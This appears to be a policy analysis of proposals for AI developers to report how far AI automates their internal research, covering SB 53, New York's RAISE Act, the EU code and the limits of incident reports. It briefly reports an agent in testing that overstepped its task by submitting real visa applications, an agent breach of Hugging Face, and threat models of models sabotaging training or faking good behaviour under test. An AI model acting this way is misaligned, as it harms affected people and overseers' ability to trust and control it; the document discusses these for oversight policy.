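An earlier case shows what can go wrong when a company picks its own evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR also criticised the way Anthropic summarised its evidence. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which is the stage an early warning is supposed to detect.

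Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It says they will monitor measures such as the ones it published. A separate METR review, released on November 5, gives some idea of what this could achieve. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, and this was made public even though it is an alarming finding for a company calling for a slowdown.

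However, Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Fist and colleagues also ask companies to publish the causes of progress. They expected competitors to know most of the general science already, but McCandlish evidently thinks that competitors don't know these causes. If he is right, voluntary publication will reveal more about how much work AI does than about why progress is speeding up, even at a company that wants to be open.

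In addition to publication, Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and internal deployments. A government mandate doesn't guarantee a steady supply of information. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from frontier developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never completed it.

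OpenAI supports a public reporting requirement and plans to keep reporting even without one, while protecting security and proprietary information. Its proposal would combine ARI's legal duty to report with Fist and colleagues' public disclosure. It would also let outsiders criticize automation figures, as Redwood did, and prevent companies from ending publication when the figures became unfavorable.

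## The case for reporting the risks of internal use, as current law does

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report confidentially on how their internal models might contribute to a catastrophe, but they can leave out how much research the models do. Some people would build on this approach because they think a government mainly needs to know whether a company's internal use is dangerous. In their view, the degree of automation matters only as part of that assessment.

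A good report on the risks of internal use would explain dangers that a figure for automation can miss. Suppose one company lets AI agents run 60% of its experiments on a closed system, where they can't reach the internet or change the code that trains its next model. Another uses AI for only 10% of its research, but has given several hundred employees a helpful-only model that can edit its training code. The automation figures would make the first company look more worrying, although the second has probably taken the greater risk.

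### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires "large frontier developers" to give the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ..." of their models. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The summary is due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The company picks the alternative schedule and only has to tell the office in writing. It could propose reporting every six months, and the law sets no maximum interval.

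SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, in terms of mass casualties or very large property damage from a single incident. Faster AI research does not meet this definition by itself, so it belongs in the summary only if it makes such an incident more likely. The law does not require developers to report an automation figure or describe the work their internal models do.

Large developers must also publish safety frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The frameworks must explain how developers review their safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". When a developer reports a critical safety incident, it must say whether internal use was involved. But the full transparency report on a model is due only when the developer makes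 the model available to others. For a model that only employees use, the quarterly summary is the one document the state regularly receives.

The legislature softened the bill before passing it. According to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly, late changes removed risk assessments for models that developers use internally, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The bill kept the duty to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

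Few people will read those summaries, because the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and they are exempt from California's public records law. Kwon and Casper, in a January 2026 paper comparing the rules on internal deployment, cite a clause of SB 53 that lets officials pass reports on to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. That clause names only incident reports and reports from employees, so a quarterly summary has no explicit route to anyone outside the office who could act on it. The yearly public report that the office must produce from 2027 covers only incidents.

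SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Early in the year, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, and companies had to use the contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

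New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, copies most of SB 53's wording on internal use. Large developers will have to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks to the state's Department of Financial Services. They will also have to register with the department before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections, and it doesn't require an automation figure either.

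The European Union comes closest to asking about automation. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act and binds only those that sign it. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess. Signatories must also describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but a few paragraphs with no numbers could meet this requirement.

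The timing is less helpful. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report containing this description is due when a company puts a model on the European market. Before then, the AI Office mainly gets the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. The EU would therefore learn more than California about how a company used a model in research, but possibly months later, and it would never get the detailed report on a model the company kept to itself.

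Illinois followed California's example in passing its own law, SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which requires an automation figure. These similarities do not establish whether Illinois also requires a regular summary of the risks of internal use, or which office would receive it.

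There is no general federal duty of this kind. According to a September 2026 explainer from CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, a US company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the behaviour has caused a data breach, hurt consumers or affected investors. The bills in Congress would change that for some models.

### What a fuller risk report would contain

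These laws let companies decide what goes into a summary. Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide to fill that gap with a single standard that would satisfy the laws of California, New York and the EU. They want each report to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's internal use is acceptably safe.

Reports on the risks of internal use look at two sources of danger. An AI system could cause harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor, or an employee could misuse or steal a model. For each danger, the company would assess means, motive and opportunity. If an agent might plant a hidden flaw in the training code, for example, the company would report whether the model is skilled enough to do this unnoticed, whether tests give any sign that it would try, and whether its permissions and the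 company's monitoring would let it succeed.

Automation figures appear in this scheme as evidence of means. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that companies report:

- the fraction of software tasks that the model can solve in the company's own code;
- how much less computing power the company needs each year to reach the same performance;
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed and coded, compared with experiments by people;
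- spending on running AI for research, compared with researchers' salaries;
- how AI alone, people alone, and people working with AI perform on matched research tasks.

Some of the evidence on opportunity also concerns automation. A company would describe what it uses its models for, especially in important decisions such as approving a training run or dividing up computing power. It would also report how much AI-written code it adds to its production systems without human review.

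This is much of what ARI wants to know, and Maheshwari and colleagues agree that detailed reports on automation could warn governments of accelerating progress. But ARI would require every filing to include the compute share. Under the IAPS guide, a company could leave out the comparison of computing power if it explained why that evidence was uninformative in its case. The figures support a conclusion about danger, so a company that had other ways to show its models were safe would have less reason to include them.

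The guide also proposes that a company write a new report within 14 days if its earlier safety case no longer holds, for example because the model has become more capable or gained wider permissions. ARI allows four business days for a material-change report. Otherwise, the company would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one. Routine reports could be short and largely repeat the previous one.

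Maheshwari and colleagues expect some safety cases to weaken over time. A company can argue today that its model isn't skilled enough to sabotage its research, but that argument fails as models improve. The company would then have to rely on its controls, and eventually on evidence that the model won't try to cause harm. That evidence is hard to collect because models sometimes fake good behaviour in tests. The guide therefore asks companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to state how uncertain they are.

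*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter list of questions in four categories, including capabilities, safety mitigations and governance. The capabilities questions cover how an internal model compares with the company's public ones and how much computing power the company uses to run it. The safety questions cover monitoring and whether anyone has tried to defeat it. The governance questions cover who may use the model, for what, and how often the company reviews its rules.

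The fourth category, usage, comes closest to measuring automation. Charnock and colleagues would ask companies what kinds of task the models do, how long they typically work without human direction, from seconds to days, and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. They also count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. Under the usual definition, a company could stop reporting on a model after releasing it, even if the model was doing more research than before.

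They see two benefits in disclosing usage. First, if something goes wrong, outsiders who know what the models were doing can judge how serious it might be. A flaw in a model that helps write code for the next generation could spread much further than a flaw in one that summarises papers. Second, knowing how long agents work alone and how much of their output people check helps outsiders estimate how much damage an agent could do before anyone stopped it.

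Disclosing how it uses AI could harm a company. Competitors could learn where in the training process AI is useful, or find uses they hadn't thought of. A company that admitted to little human oversight might also attract criticism or an investigation. Charnock and colleagues think public summaries could stay general, with the details going to regulators or trusted evaluators. They accept that the company might still face criticism or an investigation, since a regulator might object to what it read.

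Their priorities reflect these drawbacks. Of the four disclosures they consider most useful for the least trouble, one is from the usage category (the share of changes to the training systems that an expert reviews). The other three concern dangerous behaviour, safeguards, and the gap between internal and public models. Their list leaves out the kinds of task and the time agents spend working alone. They also warn that publishing how much computing power companies devote to internal models might lead rivals to speed up their own research.

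### What current reports miss

Kwon and Casper looked for ways internal models could escape these rules. Part of the problem is deciding when the rules apply. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively", which could refer to how many employees use a model, how long they have used it, or how much the company relies on it. A company can also start using a model gradually. Researchers might try it on a few problems in March and depend on it by June, without anyone having decided to deploy it.

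Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. Customers expect a released product to stay fairly stable, but a company can retrain its internal model on its own code, connect it to other agents or make several versions of it at any time. In one example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January and makes small changes every day in February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company has classed each change as too minor to report. The EU code has a similar weakness. It requires an update when a company has reason to believe its earlier safety argument no longer holds, and the company makes that judgment itself.

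Officials would struggle to notice such a mistake. They receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither state law provides for an independent check of the summaries' accuracy. New York's register will identify the companies to watch but not the models they use internally. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025) similarly complained that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law.

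Charnock and colleagues are less worried about dishonesty. Companies must publish their safety frameworks, which creates a written record that regulators can use against them if their claims are false. This may deter lies, but it does less to prevent honest reports that leave out something important. SB 53 also makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies may examine their own practices less closely if they have to disclose what they find. California's duty covers "any assessment", so a company that assessed its internal use less thoroughly would have less to summarise.

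The Carnegie study is more sympathetic to the law. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way for governments to avoid choosing between acting too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting until it may be too late. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while public bodies check their claims. The study focuses on how to make this work, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

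Even so, the study describes SB 53 as a first step. It concludes that California needs stronger ways to evaluate AI systems and better information about serious incidents. It also calls for a response to recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI fully automating AI research and describes as a novel challenge. The study is therefore weak support for the view that reports on danger are enough, because even supporters of the law's approach think automated research needs a further response.

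### Two filings from an invented company

A risk summary gives officials the developer's conclusion, which can stay the same while the facts behind it change. Suppose a company sends California a summary for each of two quarters. The table shows what each summary contains, followed by facts the company knows but the law does not require it to report. All the figures are invented.

| | January to March | April to June |
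|---|---|---|
| **In the summary** | | |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Low | Low |
| Critical safety incidents | None | None |
| Monitoring | Software screens every agent session | Software screens every agent session |
| **Not in the summary** | | |
| Research computing used for work agents ran on their own | 15% | 45% |
| Typical time an agent works before a person steps in | 40 minutes | 6 hours |
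| Changes to the training code | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Changes that an expert reviewed | 9,000 | 15,000 |

A regulator would learn that the company had assessed its internal use twice, reached the same conclusion both times and kept its monitoring in place. The regulator would also have a written statement to compare with later events, though nothing in the statement would give it a reason to call the company.

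Inside the company, agents' share of the computing has tripled, and they work nine times as long before a person steps in. The number of changes to the training code that no expert reviewed has risen from 1,000 to 15,000. The company could still truthfully add that its experts reviewed two-thirds more changes than in the previous quarter. It could also defend its conclusion, because the software flagged nothing serious, the model passed its safety tests, and nobody has shown that unreviewed code makes a disaster likely.

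For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its conclusion about automated research together with its doubts and its staff's fourfold productivity figure. A summary of the conclusion alone would have met California's requirement but left out the part that outsiders later disputed.

The IAPS guide would do better. The company would have to explain why it was still safe to let agents change the training code when experts reviewed only half of the changes, since this gives a misbehaving agent more opportunity. If the company decided that its earlier safety case no longer held, officials would hear within 14 days. Charnock and colleagues would require the company to report the share of changes that experts reviewed, which fell from 90% to 50%, and any new sensitive use of AI, even when the company thinks its existing safety case covers it. But the company might not count agents doing more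 of the same work as a new use.

The guide has another weakness. Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to show that their internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This is a sensible way to assess misuse, since an employee gains little from an internal model if anyone can buy one as good, but it can hide the automation of research. If a competitor released an equally capable model, a company could argue that its own model added less risk than before, even as agents took over more of its research.

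People who favour risk reports could answer that a regulator should ask for the missing figures. SB 53 doesn't expressly let the Office of Emergency Services decide what a summary contains, but the office sets up the system for submitting summaries and could include questions there. If companies had to answer them, their risk reports would contain much of what ARI wants, and officials could read the figures alongside the company's explanation of its safeguards. But officials would then be using the degree of automation to check the company's assessment, rather than considering it only as part of that assessment.

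The larger difficulty is that a risk report covers the models a company uses now, while an early warning concerns the models it will have next year. The company in the example might be right that its current model is safe, and might also be about to build the next one in half the usual time. Supporters can reply that the next model will get its own safety case before staff use it widely. This reply holds as long as companies can test new models, and officials can respond, at the faster pace.

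California is already considering changes. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to bring outside evaluators into AI companies, have independent bodies verify safety frameworks, and widen incident reporting to include more cases of lost control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement and require transparency about its dangers. The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as AI designing its successor without human input. A reporting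 duty based on that definition would not cover the company in the example, where people still reviewed half of the changes to the training code.

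## The case against a separate reporting duty

Opponents of a separate duty want the government to learn about harm and dangerous abilities but leave companies' research methods alone. They mostly argue about AI rules in general, but their reasons also apply to ARI's quarterly filings. Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, September 2026) is one of the clearest statements of their case. The Trump administration also dislikes burdensome rules. The technology industry is divided on the question. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports what one industry coalition, Chamber of Progress, hopes for from the Congress that meets in January.

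### Incident reports and safety tests

Castro thinks governments and companies should deal with risks they can measure, such as fraud, cyberattacks and agents that find ways around their restrictions. He is less persuaded by warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, because an AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with people's, gain enough autonomy and resources, avoid detection, and then overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps in controlled settings, but Castro sees little evidence that the whole sequence would happen.

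An automation figure covers only the start of that chain. If agents run 40% of a company's research computing on their own, that alone harms nobody. An incident report gives officials something specific to act on, as a case from October 2026 shows. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model in testing to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Officials knew which website to check and which company to call, and Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat.

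However, an incident report comes after the event. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications about two months after the last one. A strict deadline would have shortened that delay, but the report would still have come after the first application. Reporting after the event matters little when the harm is small and officials can repair it. It matters more if the concern is that AI research will speed up, because a company could automate most of its research without any incident, and the first serious incident might involve a far more capable model.

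Current rules don't reliably reveal incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. California officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Lawmakers could fix these faults, which are therefore a stronger argument against relying on today's incident rules than against incident reporting itself.

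Opponents can also point to tests that reveal dangerous abilities before anything goes wrong. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

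Thirty days could be quite early. If Anthropic had followed such a rule for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, officials would have had the model by March 8, 12 days after staff began to use it and about a week before the material-change report in the earlier example would have been due. A government might also learn more from its own copy of the model than from a filing.

The weakness of giving officials a model 30 days before release is that the company may already have used it internally for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, so officials would have received it after about five. They would never receive a model that a company kept for its own researchers. Testing also depends on the testers' resources. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has a yearly budget of only $15 million, while its British counterpart has nearly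 $90 million, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

People who expect research automation to sharply accelerate AI progress have a further objection to waiting for incidents. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI until 2026 and still advises it, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Castro would probably answer that a frightening forecast isn't evidence. But Castro also thinks that uncertainty about catastrophic risks justifies research, and automation reports would supply data for that research.

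### Public benchmarks

If automation speeds up AI research, new models should start to beat the old trend, and independent groups already track that trend in public. Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026, when Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research work by the company's own count. A sceptic could conclude that officials should watch results and ignore how companies get them. Benchmarks would also apply equally to every developer, including foreign ones that would never file a report in Washington.

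But public benchmarks measure only models that outsiders can test. If an acceleration began inside a company, those benchmarks would show it only when the improved model was released, after staff had already used that model to work on the next one. METR's November finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace relied on internal evidence, which public benchmarks can't provide.

Outsiders are starting to see more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems:

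- Apollo Research will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults.

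These assignments concern how the models behave and how well OpenAI supervises them. None involves measuring how much research the models do or how fast progress is, although an evaluator with this much access could probably find out if OpenAI agreed.

OpenAI has also proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as a common industry measure of progress to be used alongside other tests. A developer can calculate it while a model is still in training, so it could reveal a gain before release. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI produced its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't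 verify them. Once a benchmark covers unreleased models, companies have to supply the results themselves, so the sceptic would also need a reporting duty, though for capabilities instead of automation.

### Cost and later controls

To file regularly, a company would have to track which computing jobs agents ran on their own, keep records that an examiner could check, and watch for material changes. Suppose this took ten employees at $500,000 each, or $5 million a year. That would add 5% to the training costs of a company that just met ARI's $100 million threshold, and 0.5% for a company that spent $1 billion. These salaries and staff numbers are invented, and they leave out senior researchers' time, but direct costs on this scale would not stop a frontier developer from competing. Anthropic and OpenAI already voluntarily produce figures similar to those a filing would require.

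The administration's broader complaint about cost concerns differing state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order meant to protect companies from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime" under those laws. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* adds that the order created a process for identifying state policies to challenge, and that the Justice Department formed a task force in January to challenge state AI laws. The cost of compliance is a good argument against 50 sets of rules, but a weaker one against a single federal filing from a handful of companies, especially if that filing replaced state requirements.

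The more serious worry is how a government might use the figures. In November Castro warned, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, that progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite behind pauses in AI development, limits on data centres and expansive regulations. He accepts that some of their proposals address legitimate concerns, and he favours federal spending on safety research and support for CAISI. Regular figures on automation would make some of the controls he fears easier to write, because a legislature can't easily cap something that nobody measures.

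Some supporters of reporting want such controls, as Lifland's plan and California's recent recommendations show. A later Congress could still pass a limit despite ARI's promise not to punish truthful disclosure.

Supporters can reply that people are demanding controls anyway. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI did so hours after Amodei presented legislative proposals on the pace of development. If Congress is going to debate limits, better data could lead it to reject a bad one. This is a reasonable reply for someone who is undecided about a slowdown, but someone who is sure that any slowdown would be a mistake still has a reason to oppose collecting the data.

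### The incentive to inflate

A company seeking investment has a reason to exaggerate how much of its research AI does, because a high figure suggests that it will release better models sooner and with fewer researchers. In October, Anthropic filed its Form S-1, the document a company submits before it sells shares to the public. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, covered both Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's graphs of research acceleration.

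A company could cause a false alarm without lying. Suppose agents run 20% of its research computing on their own in one quarter and 22% in the next. If the company then started counting jobs that a person designed and an agent only launched, it might report 35% for the second quarter. Officials would see a sudden jump, most of which came from the new way of counting. After several false alarms, they might ignore a real one.

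This argument is stronger against voluntary publication than against ARI's plan. A confidential filing gives a company nothing to show investors, and the regulator would decide what counts. Companies also have an opposite motive to report too little, because they fear alarming regulators. Nobody knows which motive would be stronger, and that could change once a company finished selling its shares. Even an honest company might report a misleading number, because automation is hard to measure.

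### What the administration has chosen instead

The administration has relied on companies' voluntary commitments and on incident notices. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

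The companies committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The Accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, leaves room for a later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps".

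The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so in principle it reaches models that customers never see. But the Accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways as risks, and doesn't mention research automation. An auditor might still discover that agents were doing most of a company's research, but would report this to the company's board. Delo notes that the Accord doesn't require anyone to notify regulators.

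Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, with Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, is responsible for how companies report to the government. According to CNA, the White House wants him to develop ways for companies to give "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. These warnings would be early only in that officials would hear soon after something went wrong. "Other issues" could include a jump in automation, but the White House has not indicated that it does.

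Two other parts of the task force's work might touch on the subject. At its first meeting, on October 15, it commissioned a study of AI risks that will cover "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton also wants candid talks with companies about new technical developments, as long as the government is "not holding people back" (MeriTalk, 2026). Officials could hear about automation in these talks, though each company would choose what to tell them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the administration was not publishing its rules for frontier models, so outsiders can't check whether they include questions about automation.

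Since October the administration has mostly added detail on incidents. The day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, and gave the visa applications as an example of why. In November its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, hoping companies would then report serious ones, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. ARI's promise not to punish truthful reports rests on the same idea. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose duties include advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super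 Intelligence Task Force*.

On December 3 the White House said that each of the Accord's signatories would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, they would have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have a board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones concerns how much research AI does. The task force's recommendations to Trump are due in mid-February, when its 120 days end.

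## Does research automation rise before capabilities jump?

Even accurate reports on automation can warn a government early only if events happen in a particular order. A company has to have capable models in-house before it releases them. AI's share of the research has to rise before the research speeds up, and the research has to speed up before models with dangerous new abilities appear.

### Models that only employees can use

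The best-supported claim is that companies have better models than the public does. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had several unreleased models newer than Claude Mythos Preview. METR saw test scores for three of them between August and October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that all three were better than any model the public had seen.

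Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one number. The internal models' scores make it hard to maintain that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the pace at 1.7 times its earlier rate, and METR, which could include the newest models, put it at 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

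Several forecasters responded by bringing forward their dates for fully automated AI research, as Zvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, although he thinks the companies' own statements should have persuaded them months earlier. However, much of what METR added to those statements was benchmark scores, which measure how good the models are, not how much research they do. The episode therefore supports reporting internal capabilities at least as much as reporting automation.

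### Why automation can rise while output barely moves

Suppose a project would take a team 100 days without AI, and AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster than people would. The rest of the work still takes 100 × (1 − f) days, and AI's part takes 100 × f/s days. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster, and the same calculation applies to research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026. If it did that part ten times as fast as people, a 100-day project would take 74 + 2.6 = 76.6 days, a speedup of about 1.3 times. If AI did 90% of the work at the same speed, the project would take 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3 times.

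| Share of the work AI does | Days for a 100-day project, AI ten times faster | Overall speedup | Speedup if AI's part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 26% | 76.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 55 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 32.5 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 19 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Early gains in automation barely raise the overall pace of research because people still do most of the work at the old speed. If AI works ten times as fast as staff, raising its share of the work from zero to 26% adds 0.3 to the speedup, while raising it from 64% to 90% adds 2.9. A company would have to automate about 56% of its research to double its pace.

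Officials would see AI's share of research work rise from almost nothing to half before output had doubled, with most of the acceleration still to come. This is the best reason to expect automation figures to give a warning.

The formula leaves out the help AI gives people with the work they still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advances mainly through this kind of help, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Suppose the help lets people do the remaining 74% of the work 1.6 times as fast. That part takes 46 days instead of 74, and the whole project goes about twice as fast, although Claude still leads only 26% of it. ARI's compute share would count only the work that agents do autonomously, so it could stay low while a company doubled its pace.

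### Scarce computing power and harder ideas

Researchers also need computers to run their experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training runs of its models used 10%. If agents wrote ten times as many experiments and the company had no more chips, most would have to wait, but the company would still gain something because it could pick the most promising ones.

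Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since progress also depends on computing power. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Todd's numbers imply a power of about 0.39. A real fourfold gain in productivity would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a sixfold gain. That sixfold figure lies between the fivefold guess from Redwood's author and the eightfold figure he attributed to the AI Futures Project's model.

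Research also tends to get harder as people find the easy improvements. Some parts of a system have a natural limit. For example, if a piece of code already runs at half the maximum efficiency of its chip, agents can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly makes the easiest improvements and then stalls. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing. If agents make one step use a tenth as much, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that step used no computing, the total would stay at 50 until someone improved the other.

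These limits delay the acceleration, which gives a government more time after the automation figures start to rise. They could also prevent it altogether, in which case officials would have prepared for something that never came. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work to dampen the effect, but still find at least some speedup plausible.

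### Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

Until the autumn of 2026, public evidence mostly pointed to steady progress. Todd writes that Epoch believes its index began rising faster in early 2024, and Epoch's figures had shown no further speedup by August 2026. Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it on the existing trend in Epoch's version of the index.

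Todd thought Anthropic's version probably contained more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for automating research. But a reader of his post pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two results were not independent. Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were that it was a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind and caught up, or that the company had trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which fits the second explanation. Todd doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough to cause the jump.

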